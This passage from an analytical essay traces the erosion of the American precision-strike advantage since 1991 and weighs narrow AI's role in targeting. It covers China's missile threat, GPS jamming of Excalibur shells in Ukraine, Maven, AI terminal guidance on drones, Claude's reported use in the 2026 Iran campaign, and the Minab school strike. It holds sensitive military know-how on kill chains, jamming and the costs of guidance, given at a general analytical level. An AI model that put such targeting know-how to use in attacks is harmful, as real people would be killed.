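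These gains came slowly, even for the United States, which owned the technology. In Afghanistan in late 2001, the Secretary of Defense had to approve strikes on most targets that appeared suddenly, which sometimes caused significant delays. About half the laser-guided bombs that Navy aircraft dropped on air defences in the first months missed. Watts blames too little practice and an unreliable targeting pod.

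The Pentagon used part of the gain to save money. Gunzinger and Clark argue that the expectation that one or two weapons would destroy each target helped justify repeated cuts in the forces that delivered those weapons. Between 2000 and 2015 the Air Force retired nearly a quarter of its fighters and a third of its B-1 bombers. About 96% of the guided munitions the Pentagon bought over roughly the same period were short-range, so aircraft had to release them fairly close to the target.

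That mix suited wars against weak air defences, in which nearly every guided weapon reached its target. Coalition forces averaged 1.5 guided weapons per target in 2003. If an enemy had shot down or diverted three out of every four, they would have needed about six per target to achieve the same result. Gunzinger and Clark were arguing for new weapons, so they had a reason to emphasise this weakness, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on their recommendations.

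### Winning battles and reaching political aims

The advantage in open battle was at least as large in 2003 as in 1991. Watts cites his colleague Robert Work's view that Iraq's armoured forces had become little more than aim-points for bombs. The political results of the victories varied much more.

Lambeth (2013) classes the 1991 and 1999 campaigns as limited exercises in coercion, and both succeeded on those terms. The United States wanted Iraq out of Kuwait and Serbian forces out of Kosovo, and either government could comply by withdrawing. In the later wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States removed the governments and then had to help build new ones. Guided weapons were much less useful for building a government. An insurgency spread through Iraq within months, and the Taliban retook Afghanistan in August 2021.

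A commentary on the air war against the Islamic State group, posted by CSBA, calls guided weapons' record of achieving national aims "surprisingly mixed". Even Kosovo is a less clear success for bombing than it looks, because the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, had also lost Russian support and faced a possible ground invasion by the time he gave in.

### Why rivals did not build their own

The duels that Marshall had expected between rival reconnaissance-strike complexes had not taken place by 2007, and Watts thought the main reason was cost. A guidance kit is cheap, but finding targets anywhere in the world and striking them promptly takes reconnaissance satellites, radar aircraft, long-range bombers and a navigation system. After the Cold War, only the United States could afford to maintain a worldwide navigation service as good as GPS. Watts found, somewhat to his surprise, that other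 countries had copied German armoured warfare far more easily than precision strike.

Using 250 JDAMs a day for 30 days would cost about $180 million, according to Watts's slides, while using the same number of Tomahawk cruise missiles would cost $14.7 billion. JDAMs are only an option for a country that already has aircraft able to get near the target and survive. A country without such aircraft has to buy missiles that can cover the distance themselves, which makes every shot more expensive.

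By 2013 Watts was giving more weight to how much each country needed a precision-strike force. The United States had commitments around the world and was fighting long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Britain and France had the technical ability to build a similar force but would not spend the money. Russia lacked both the money and a pressing reason. Watts also stressed how hard it was to make the parts of such a force work together against targets that move or appear briefly. The United States itself had failed to do this when it hunted Iraq's Scud launchers.

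If rivals lack a capability because it is too expensive, the lead should last until one of them grows rich or the components become cheap. But if they simply don't need it, the lead can disappear once a capable state decides that it does. Events since 2007 suggest that both cost and need mattered, since China became richer and had a strong reason to build precision-strike weapons, while navigation and guidance became cheaper for everyone.

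Watts's 2007 test also made the monopoly look more complete than it was. He asked whether any other country could carry out prompt precision strikes anywhere on the globe, but few countries had reason to try. China mainly needed to reach Taiwan and the American forces that might defend it. A country can therefore fail Watts's test and still take away most of the American advantage in the one region it cares about.

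Twenty years is a long time for a military lead of this kind. Britain invented carrier aviation during the First World War, but the United States and Japan had overtaken the British by the late 1930s. The American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted only four years, until the Soviet test of 1949.

### How weaker opponents avoided the strength

States that could not afford a reconnaissance-strike complex tried to make the American one less useful. In Kosovo, Serbian troops hid their vehicles in woods and villages and set out dummy tanks, which aimed to disrupt the finding and identifying steps of the kill chain. NATO and its critics later disagreed about how many real tanks the bombing had destroyed, but the army drove out of the province with much of its equipment. In a study of the Air Force's options for air-to-ground weapons, Kosan concluded that recent operations had shown a need for precise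 weapons against mobile targets.

Andrew Krepinevich had anticipated some of this in a 1993 update of his assessment, which Watts describes. He warned of a "street fighter state" that would accept heavy punishment and combine some precise weapons with fighting in difficult terrain or attacks on civilians. Even so, most Pentagon war games in the 1990s assumed an opponent with its own reconnaissance-strike complex.

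By 2007 Watts thought American superiority had left America's opponents with two main options, insurgency and nuclear weapons. Insurgents in Iraq ambushed patrols and drew American troops into fighting in cities, where there were few tank columns for radar to detect. American special operations forces adapted by building a network that could find and strike individual insurgent and terrorist commanders in near real time, a much harder task than hitting a parked tank. But killing commanders did not prevent the Taliban from returning to power.

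Watts regarded the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran as understandable attempts to ensure their governments' survival. This is a plausible reason for them to have continued the programmes, but both countries began their nuclear work before 1991, so fear of American guided weapons cannot be the whole explanation. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006. The United States and Israel attacked Iran, which had no known nuclear weapon, in February 2026.

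### How the near-monopoly ended

China built missiles that could reach the bases and ships from which the United States would have to fight. In 2013 Watts wrote that China's short-range ballistic missiles already threatened Taiwan and that longer-range ones would be able to reach American bases in East Asia, but he still saw formidable barriers to matching the United States. Two years later Gunzinger and Clark, at the same institute, wrote that China had a reconnaissance-strike complex that could attack American ships beyond the horizon and threaten air bases and ports throughout the Western Pacific.

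The two reports reach different conclusions partly because Watts asked about distant theatres, while Gunzinger and Clark asked about China's own region. Gunzinger and Clark's claim is also stronger for bases than for ships. An airfield doesn't move, but a ballistic missile aimed at a moving aircraft carrier needs updates on the ship's position during its flight, so the whole network has to work under attack. China has not used these forces in a war, so its ability to hit ships is much less certain than its ability to hit bases.

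Watts distinguishes long-range from short-range precision strike by whether the attacker needs a near-real-time targeting network, regardless of distance. An accurate missile with enough range is generally enough to hit a fixed target whose position is known. The United States fights far from home and relies on large fixed bases, so its opponents could do it serious harm with only the missiles, which are the easier half of a reconnaissance-strike complex.

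Meanwhile, satellite navigation was no longer an American speciality. Russia restored its GLONASS system to full strength in 2011, and China and the European Union were each building one. A country or armed group could now guide a weapon by satellite with only a receiver, without maintaining satellites of its own.

Guidance also became cheap enough for ordinary artillery. Watts describes a kit that screws into the nose of a 155-millimetre shell, with a target price below $3,000. At a range of 30 kilometres, the kit reduces the shell's CEP from 260 metres to 30. By the hit formula for guided and unguided weapons, this raises the chance that a single shell lands within 50 metres of its target, the shell's lethal radius, from about 2.5% to about 85%. Watts listed ten countries that were making short-range guided weapons, including Iran, and said many were willing to sell them. He expected some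 of these weapons to reach groups such as Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese movement.

The Houthis, a Yemeni movement also backed by Iran, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones in late 2023. They sank several and drove much of the traffic onto the longer route around Africa. American air strikes on their launchers and weapons stores did not quickly stop the attacks.

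### Jamming in Ukraine

Russia found a cheaper way to make some American guided weapons less effective, by jamming the GPS signals they rely on. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a transmitter on the same frequencies can drown them out.

The clearest case is Excalibur, an American 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by GPS. DOT&E (2014), the Pentagon's office for operational testing, rated a new version 97% reliable and gave its accuracy as better than 10 metres. It did far worse in Ukraine once Russia adjusted its jamming. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, told Congress in March 2024 that its success rate fell from 70% to 6% within six weeks, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (Isegoria, 2024).

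Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by the *Washington Post* describe a slower fall from a lower starting point. According to TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming*, the assessments put the hit rate, based on direct observation, above 50% in early 2023 and below 10% some months later. Ukraine stopped using the shells that year, according to the *Post*'s article in the Sun Journal. The accounts agree that the shells lost most of their effectiveness. Gunners need an average of 1.4 shells for each hit at a 70% success rate, and about 17 at 6%.

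Some other satellite-guided weapons performed better. The same assessments, as reported in The Aviationist's *US-made GBU-39 SDB Glide Bomb is Beating Russian Jamming In Ukraine* (2024), found that nearly 90% of GBU-39 small glide bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets. A version that Ukrainian forces launched from the ground was ineffective. *Jamming JDAM*, published by RUSI, a London defence research institute, discusses leaked American documents suggesting that jamming caused some of the larger JDAM bombs to miss.

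Patt also told Congress that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. The records of the glide bomb and of Russia's own missiles make this doubtful as a general rule. RUSI's *Iskander* reports that by 24 October 2025 Russia had fired 939 Iskander and Kinzhal ballistic missiles at Ukraine, and the defenders had intercepted 227, or 24%. Ukraine stopped all or most of the missiles in only 18 of the 345 attacks, so the rate in a typical attack was lower still. These figures don't show how many of the remaining missiles hit their targets, but most got past the defences after three years of war. How quickly a guided weapon loses its value seems to depend heavily on its guidance method and on how an enemy can interfere with it.

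### Iranian strikes on American bases in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and Iran replied with missiles and drones against American bases across the region. A ceasefire largely halted the fighting in April, but the fighting resumed in the summer. In July an attack on Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan killed four American soldiers, as The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported.

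Iran attacked the sensors and communications that American guided weapons depend on. The most complete count of the strikes comes from the Associated Press, in *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026). Through August, more than 115 strikes by Iran or militias it backed damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites with American equipment, and the cost ran to billions of dollars. Iran first concentrated on aircraft hangars and the systems that detect incoming attacks, then hit warehouses and troop housing. The Space Review says an attack on a Saudi base on 27 March reportedly damaged an E-3, a large radar aircraft that directs American air operations.

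An earlier *Washington Post* analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment. The *Post* used satellite images released by Iranian state-affiliated agencies because American imagery companies had restricted theirs at the government's request. It checked the images against lower-resolution ones and found no manipulation. According to Truthout's *Iran Damaged or Destroyed Hundreds of Targets in US Bases, Reporting Reveals*, experts who saw the images thought the strikes were highly precise because there were few stray craters. A hit rate can't be calculated from the counts because they leave out the missiles and drones that missed or were shot down.

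In 1991 Iraq's Scuds were too inaccurate to aim at particular buildings, so coalition aircraft could crowd onto nearby bases, although one Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. In 2026 American commanders moved personnel out of Iran's range at the start of the war, The New Arab reports. Two regional officials told the Associated Press that the United States had since moved many of its aircraft, air defences and other assets out of the Persian Gulf. By late April Iranian strikes had killed at least seven American service members, and more than 400 had been injured.

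American striking power was clearly far greater than Iran's. By June the Pentagon said it had hit more than 13,000 targets, according to Graphic Online's *Iran attacks damage 20 US military sites since start of war*. Experts quoted in the BBC's *More than 50 Iranian military bases damaged in US strikes* said that attacks on runways and aircraft had helped give the United States complete control of Iranian airspace. The Pentagon's total and the *Post*'s 228 damaged objects measure different things, so their ratio would be misleading. The American advantage still had not settled the conflict. At the end of October President Trump was considering new strikes, and Iran was promising major retaliation.

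### An estimate, task by task

How long the American edge lasted depends on the task and the opponent. The table gives approximate dates as of late 2026.

| Task | Opponent | How long the edge held |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting large numbers of fixed targets from the air | States with weak air defences | From 1991 to the present, about 35 years |
| Being the only country with a working reconnaissance-strike complex | All rivals | From 1991 to about 2015, or 24 years |
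| Using nearby bases without accurate return fire | China | Until about 2015, judging by weapons not yet used in war |
| Using nearby bases without accurate return fire | Iran | Until about 2020 |
| Hitting targets with GPS-guided artillery shells | Russia, in Ukraine | Between six weeks and several months |
| Finding forces that hide or mix with civilians | Serbia, Iraqi insurgents, the Taliban | Never secure |

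The date for Iran is based on its January 2020 attack on Al Asad, an Iraqi air base used by American troops, where its ballistic missiles hit several buildings. The date for China is the least certain in the table. It rests on Gunzinger and Clark's judgement, and the Chinese network might work less well in a war than they thought.

The American lead is 19 years longer if counted from the laser-guided bombs of 1972, but the US Air Force took much less advantage of the technology in those years than it could have.

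## What narrow AI adds to finding and striking targets

Guided weapons gave the United States a lasting ability to hit fixed targets, but its edge was never secure against forces that hid or mixed with civilians. Most military AI addresses this weakness. It picks out vehicles in images, combines reports from different sensors and suggests which aircraft should attack. Some steers a drone after the pilot loses contact. AI would match the gain from guided bombs only if it fixed a step in finding or striking targets that used to fail most of the time.

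### Bounded AI along the kill chain

| Function | Input | Output | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | Satellite images or drone video | A box around each object, with a label and a confidence score | Misses and wrong labels when terrain, weather or camouflage differs from the training images |
| Merging tracks | Times and positions from radars, drones, satellites and radio intercepts | One symbol on a map for each object | Two objects become one, one becomes two, or an old report passes as current |
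| Matching weapons to targets | A chosen target and the position, fuel and munitions of friendly units | A ranked list of ways to attack | A good answer based on wrong or outdated information |
| Guiding a drone's last seconds | The drone's video and a target that the pilot has marked | Steering commands | The software loses the target in smoke or clutter, or switches to a similar object |

Image detection is narrow AI. People draw boxes around vehicles, launchers and buildings in thousands of pictures, and training adjusts a neural network until its boxes match theirs. The network then gives a confidence score to each object it detects in a new picture. The user sets the minimum score at which the system reports an object. A lower minimum catches more real targets but raises more false alarms.

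An AI detector that is less accurate than a person can still be valuable if most images would otherwise go unseen. Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme, was right about 60% of the time in 2024 figures reported by Air Force Times, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. But *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that nobody ever watched some of the footage that drones recorded over Iraq and Afghanistan. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

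Suppose analysts have time to watch a tenth of the footage and spot 84% of the vehicles in it. They would find about 8% of all the vehicles. Software that scans all the footage and spots 60% of the vehicles would find seven times as many, which is close to the gain from laser guidance against bridges in 1991. False alarms reduce the benefit. If ten of 10,000 objects are missile launchers, and the software finds six of them but also flags 1% of the harmless objects, it will raise about 100 false alarms. Analysts then have about 106 objects to check instead of 10,000, but a hurried reviewer who accepts every flag will be wrong 94% of the time.

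Merging tracks mostly saves time. The software predicts where each known object should be, compares that prediction with new reports, and matches each report to an object. In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the programme, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. This is a founder's rough estimate, and it doesn't measure how often the merged picture is wrong. A bad match may attach a hostile label to a harmless vehicle.

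Maven matches weapons to a target by comparing the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. Some of this is ordinary software that doesn't need machine learning. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the work once took eight or nine separate systems, with people moving information between them by hand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in Iraq in 2003, with far fewer people. This shows a gain in productivity, but it doesn't establish that the software chose better weapons than the 2003 staff did.

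### Drones that finish an attack without a radio link

AI terminal guidance on small drones in Ukraine does the job closest to that of a 1991 guided bomb. A pilot flies the drone by watching live video from its camera. Jamming is often heaviest near the target, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends, so the picture may break up just before impact. The pilot therefore marks the target while the picture is still clear. The drone's software then follows that part of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the signal is lost. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an essay by a former naval intelligence officer, also gives jamming as the reason some drones rely on AI.

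The commonly cited hit rates come from people close to the effort. Max Makarchuk led AI work at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence technology. He told Reuters in October 2024 that most units were hitting their targets with 30–50% of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10%. He expected AI guidance to achieve a hit rate of about 80%. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated that AI guidance raised the rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, enough to cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two.

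Makarchuk's 80% figure was a forecast, and his organisation promotes such drones. Bondar's ranges describe the technology in general and don't come from a trial comparing similar crews attacking similar targets with and without it. The gain also depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Going from 10% to 80% is an eightfold improvement, but going from 50% to 80% is less than twofold, so the software should help beginners much more than experts.

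Some of the gain from AI terminal guidance only restores the hit rate drones had before the enemy adapted by jamming them. Laser guidance, by contrast, gave American crews in 1972 a hit rate they had hardly been able to achieve before. Restoring an old hit rate has military value, but it gives less of an advantage than creating a new one.

### How Maven grew

Maven began in 2017 as a project to sort drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. Its image detectors now feed the Maven Smart System, a map-based program where staff can look at a detection, choose a weapon, order the strike and watch the result. CSIS bases part of its description on unpublished Palantir documents and public demonstrations. These are better evidence of what the program can do than of how well it works under pressure.

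The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make it a permanent programme with its own budget line. The department asked for $2.3 billion in the 2027 budget for Maven and a related battle-management network.

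These numbers show that commanders want the system, though Mazol attributed part of the growth to the war in Iran. They don't measure how much the system improves a military operation. GAO, which had audited the 1991 bombing, reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its forces still had no guiding framework and no way to track progress towards concrete goals. Mazol also named secure computing power as one of the department's biggest challenges, because the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres.

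### Image models and language models in the Iran campaign

During the campaign that began on 28 February 2026, Maven used two kinds of AI. Image models found and labelled objects in pictures and video. Claude, a general-purpose language model made by Anthropic, worked mainly with text and the output of other systems. Palantir had announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. The war is good evidence about narrow AI only to the extent that its results came from the image models and other narrow software.

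Reports agree that the military used Claude but differ on how much it did:

- The *Washington Post*, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026), cited two people who said that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.
- The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, listed intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles.
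- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents. In his account, language models were not yet capable of making targeting decisions.
- Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, says that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them. It could also read damage reports and produce new lists.

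The *Post*'s sentence describes Maven and Claude together, so it doesn't show which system did each job. The coordinates more plausibly came from images and existing databases than from a language model. The Georgia Tech essay describes a similar division, with Maven's algorithms identifying possible targets and Claude helping planners sort information and set priorities. But the Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it used Claude when George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) appeared in early March.

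On this evidence, the campaign used both narrow and general AI. Detection used narrow AI, while a general-purpose model not built for targeting summarised information, answered questions and probably did part of the ranking. Its users limited its tasks, and Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to take people out of the decision to strike. The campaign is therefore evidence of what AI can add when people limit its tasks, but not of what a country could achieve using only specialised systems.

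There is less evidence on specialised systems alone, and it is older. Most of the 2023–24 exercises took place before Claude reached classified networks. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson, for her book *Project Maven*, that image models had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models had added a further fivefold gain. If that is right, the image models, which are narrow AI, contributed the larger improvement. The official had a reason to favour this conclusion, because the agency produces Maven's image models. Both figures also measure only speed.

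### What 1,000 targets in a day measures

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the *Washington Post* report reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. The official count for the first 38 days was more than 13,000 targets. After the first day, the average was about 325 a day, less than a third of the first day's total.

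The sustained pace looks less exceptional beside earlier wars. In Iraq in 2003, American forces used almost 600 guided weapons a day for 30 days, at about 1.5 per target, which is nearly 400 targets a day without Maven. The comparison is crude because the forces were different and their staffs may have counted targets differently. Still, it makes a tenfold gain across whole campaigns hard to believe. The claim may be truer of the opening day, or of how many targets each staff member can handle. The pace of strikes also depends on the supply of aircraft and munitions, which faster software does not increase.

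AI may not have found the 1,000 targets either. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that the United States prepares lists of fixed targets in Iran over decades and that military lawyers review them. They said AI is mostly useful for unknown or moving targets. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that seems to be the number struck. The *Post*'s sources said Maven had suggested "hundreds."

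Military officials see speed as an advantage in its own right. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". The argument is most convincing for a missile launcher that will drive away in minutes. It is weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years, where an extra day of checking may do little harm.

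If the target list contains errors, striking faster also means more mistaken strikes in the same amount of time. Suppose, for illustration, that one entry in 200 is wrong. A force that struck 1,000 targets on the first day would make five such mistakes that day, and 65 by the time it reached 13,000 targets. Lawfare likewise argues that AI can turn bad data into bad strikes at greater speed and scale. Klare and Harper report officials' remarks about speed and the number of targets, but those remarks include no error rate.

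### The Airwars study of Somalia

Field evidence on accuracy is scarce because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths, takes an indirect approach. It compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when, by Manson's account, Maven's image models arrived at an air base there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

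| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest came from a higher toll per strike. But the numbers are small, and a rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 would appear by chance about one time in four even if the risk in each strike had stayed the same.

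The study also cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of policy changes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. His administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that firm conclusions about AI are close to impossible while the Pentagon withholds the records.

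His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence AI reduced harm, holds for these data. The larger number of strikes is also consistent with Maven's aims, which included finding more targets and speeding up attacks. If Maven was partly responsible for the increase, a fair assessment would also have to count deaths from the additional strikes. Manson reports that the first models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the programme had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

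Shabibi describes one case in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, a farm worker named Barakat, who says they were driving home. The US military rejected his claim and did not release the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was treating the people inside as enemies.

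Asked about the Somalia study, Palantir said Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny notes that the article included no reply from the Pentagon.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

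There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had preliminarily found this, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. Michigan Public (2026) also reported a preliminary assessment that found the United States at fault. Better guidance would not have helped, just as it would not have helped in the failed strike on Saddam Hussein in April 2003.

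AI's role is less certain. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the target list, and officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target. But Klare, who calls AI's role in the strike unclear, says that according to a preliminary Central Command assessment, the site had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision.

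In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review, which Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Officials involved in the review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, since it was only one of the causes they named. A Chinese account of the American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that commercial images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database.

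The same account says that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about a target. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it. If the officials are right, the staff relied on a bounded system for a check that nobody had assigned to it. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, says Maven had also recommended the site as a target. That can be true even if people made the original mistake, because software that draws on an outdated database will repeat the database's errors.

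Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this error, because it can compare old and new images in detail and search far more public information than a person can. This is plausible, though his sources did not know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison before the strike. Central Command has apparently drawn a similar lesson. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the command has since tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence.

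The Pentagon has said little in public. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that the military was still investigating and that the United States never targets civilians, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Central Command declined to comment. It received the findings of an independent investigation in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official said the later delay was because the failures went back years. In May Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July the Associated Press found that the administration had not released the findings or directly accepted blame. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

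### Results in the war

The White House published an accounting of the campaign on 8 April. Klare reports that it listed more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, and claimed that all targets were legitimate military ones. Journalists documented damage to civilian buildings. The accounting also lists only targets struck, and GAO's work on the 1991 Gulf War showed that this number can be much higher than the number destroyed or made useless.

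AI's contribution to the damage is even harder to isolate. American aircraft would have had guided weapons and control of Iranian airspace without Maven, and nobody has compared similar operations with and without it. The number of mobile missile launchers found and destroyed would be a better test than the total number of targets, because the coalition had no confirmed success against such launchers in 1991. The categories Klare lists from the White House accounting do not include launchers.

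Iran could still hit American bases in the summer, so the faster targeting had not produced a result like that of 1991. Stanley said in September that the department was very good at the tactical uses of AI but not at linking its supply chains to sustain a long war. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days uses up munitions quickly. He questioned whether the department had the logistics to keep that up for months or years.

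## What people supplied that the machines could not

The coalition that won in 1991 had no machine that could plan a campaign, but its people gave it a great deal of general capability. Its victory therefore does not show that a decisive edge is possible without general capability. The control centre that ran the American air war had about 300 staff in peacetime and close to 2,000 during the war, counting intelligence specialists. Almost 5,000 people worked in the wider wartime control system, not including those at the combat air bases. These figures come from the first volume of the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which covers planning and command.

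People decided what to bomb, in what order and with which aircraft, and worked out what to do when the plan failed. Some of that work was routine enough for software. A country relying on narrow AI would still need people for the rest.

### The daily air tasking order

The air tasking order was the daily document that told coalition squadrons what to attack, when, and with what support. Each order covered 24 hours from 5 a.m. Riyadh time. Preparing it was supposed to take about two days:

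1. On the first morning, Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the air campaign, reviewed the night's results and gave his guidance. By late afternoon a small group under Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula had drafted a master attack plan, which listed targets, attack times and types of aircraft.
2. Overnight, other planners chose the exact aim-points and grouped the bombers with escorts and jamming aircraft. They passed on their worksheets by 4:30 a.m.
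3. On the second day another team added call signs, refuelling arrangements and airspace rules. The order was due to go out to the squadrons by 6 p.m.
4. On the third day crews flew the missions.

The first crews therefore took off about 45 hours after the meeting that had shaped their missions, and the last nearly 70 hours after it. The staff was handling three orders at any time, one for the current day and one for each of the next two.

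General Schwarzkopf had the final say on targets. Horner and his chief planner, Brigadier General Buster Glosson, briefed him every evening at seven, and Horner recalled that Schwarzkopf would point to different Iraqi units and demand attacks on those instead. Army and Marine commanders submitted their own ranked lists and complained that aircraft were not hitting their chosen targets. Schwarzkopf never created a senior board where they could argue their case, so they took it to his deputy. The allies had some influence too. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the order as the product of give and take, in which each country's liaison officers said which targets their aircraft could best attack.

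Much of the information behind these choices came by telephone. Glosson thought the intelligence staff in the theatre were too slow, so he spoke two or three times a day with Rear Admiral Michael McConnell of the Defense Intelligence Agency in Washington. This was fast, but intelligence officers in the theatre objected that nobody had validated information from such channels, and that aircraft were attacking some targets unnecessarily as a result.

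### Where the cycle lagged

The planners had five months to write the orders for the first two days of the war. Horner stopped them from completing the order for the third day because he wanted them to learn "how to do chaos war". On the second day, the team turning the third day's plan into an order needed nine or ten hours instead of the two or three they had expected. At 10 p.m. less than half of the order was ready, and Horner's operations deputy, Major General John Corder, sent it out incomplete. Tanker aircraft were then in the wrong places, or unavailable, for some of the strikes.

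The volume of work was part of the trouble. The system could handle at most 2,400 sorties a day, and by about the tenth day Glosson was asking for more than 3,000. He said that for the first three weeks the order came out between 6 and 9 p.m. A squadron that received it at 9 p.m. had eight hours before the flying day began.

Planners also kept changing the plan after it was finished. From the third day on, they altered an average of more than 500 sorties a day, or about one in six if they had scheduled 3,000. Bad weather caused about 400 changes on the fifth day alone. Some changes arrived so late that crews had no pictures of their new targets and had to pick the aim-points themselves. Squadrons got missing information by calling one another on secure telephones. F-111F units, for example, asked F-117 and F-15E units which hardened targets they had already hit. The U.S. Air Force survey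 did not establish whether the changes helped overall, because each one also added to the confusion.

A two-day cycle was good enough to win because most of the Iraqi army had dug in. A tank that planners chose on Monday would usually still be there on Wednesday. The same cycle was far too slow for Scud launchers, which drove away within minutes.

### Six changes in ten days

The most open-ended work began when the bombing of the Republican Guard went badly. American pilots had trained to attack advancing Soviet columns from low altitude, but they were bombing dispersed, dug-in vehicles from high altitude, mostly with unguided bombs. On 31 January, after two weeks of air attacks, the US Army's headquarters in the theatre estimated that the Guard was at 99% of its full strength.

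*Airpower against an Army* (Andrews, 1998) describes six changes that air commanders adopted between 27 January and 5 February. Andrews flew F-16s in the war and was taken prisoner by the Republican Guard, so he knows the subject well but is not a detached judge.

| Change | How it came about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A-10s attack far behind the front | Glosson ordered it, and wing planners got photographs through an unofficial contact | Three days of massed raids on one division, which dug in deeper and used more decoys |
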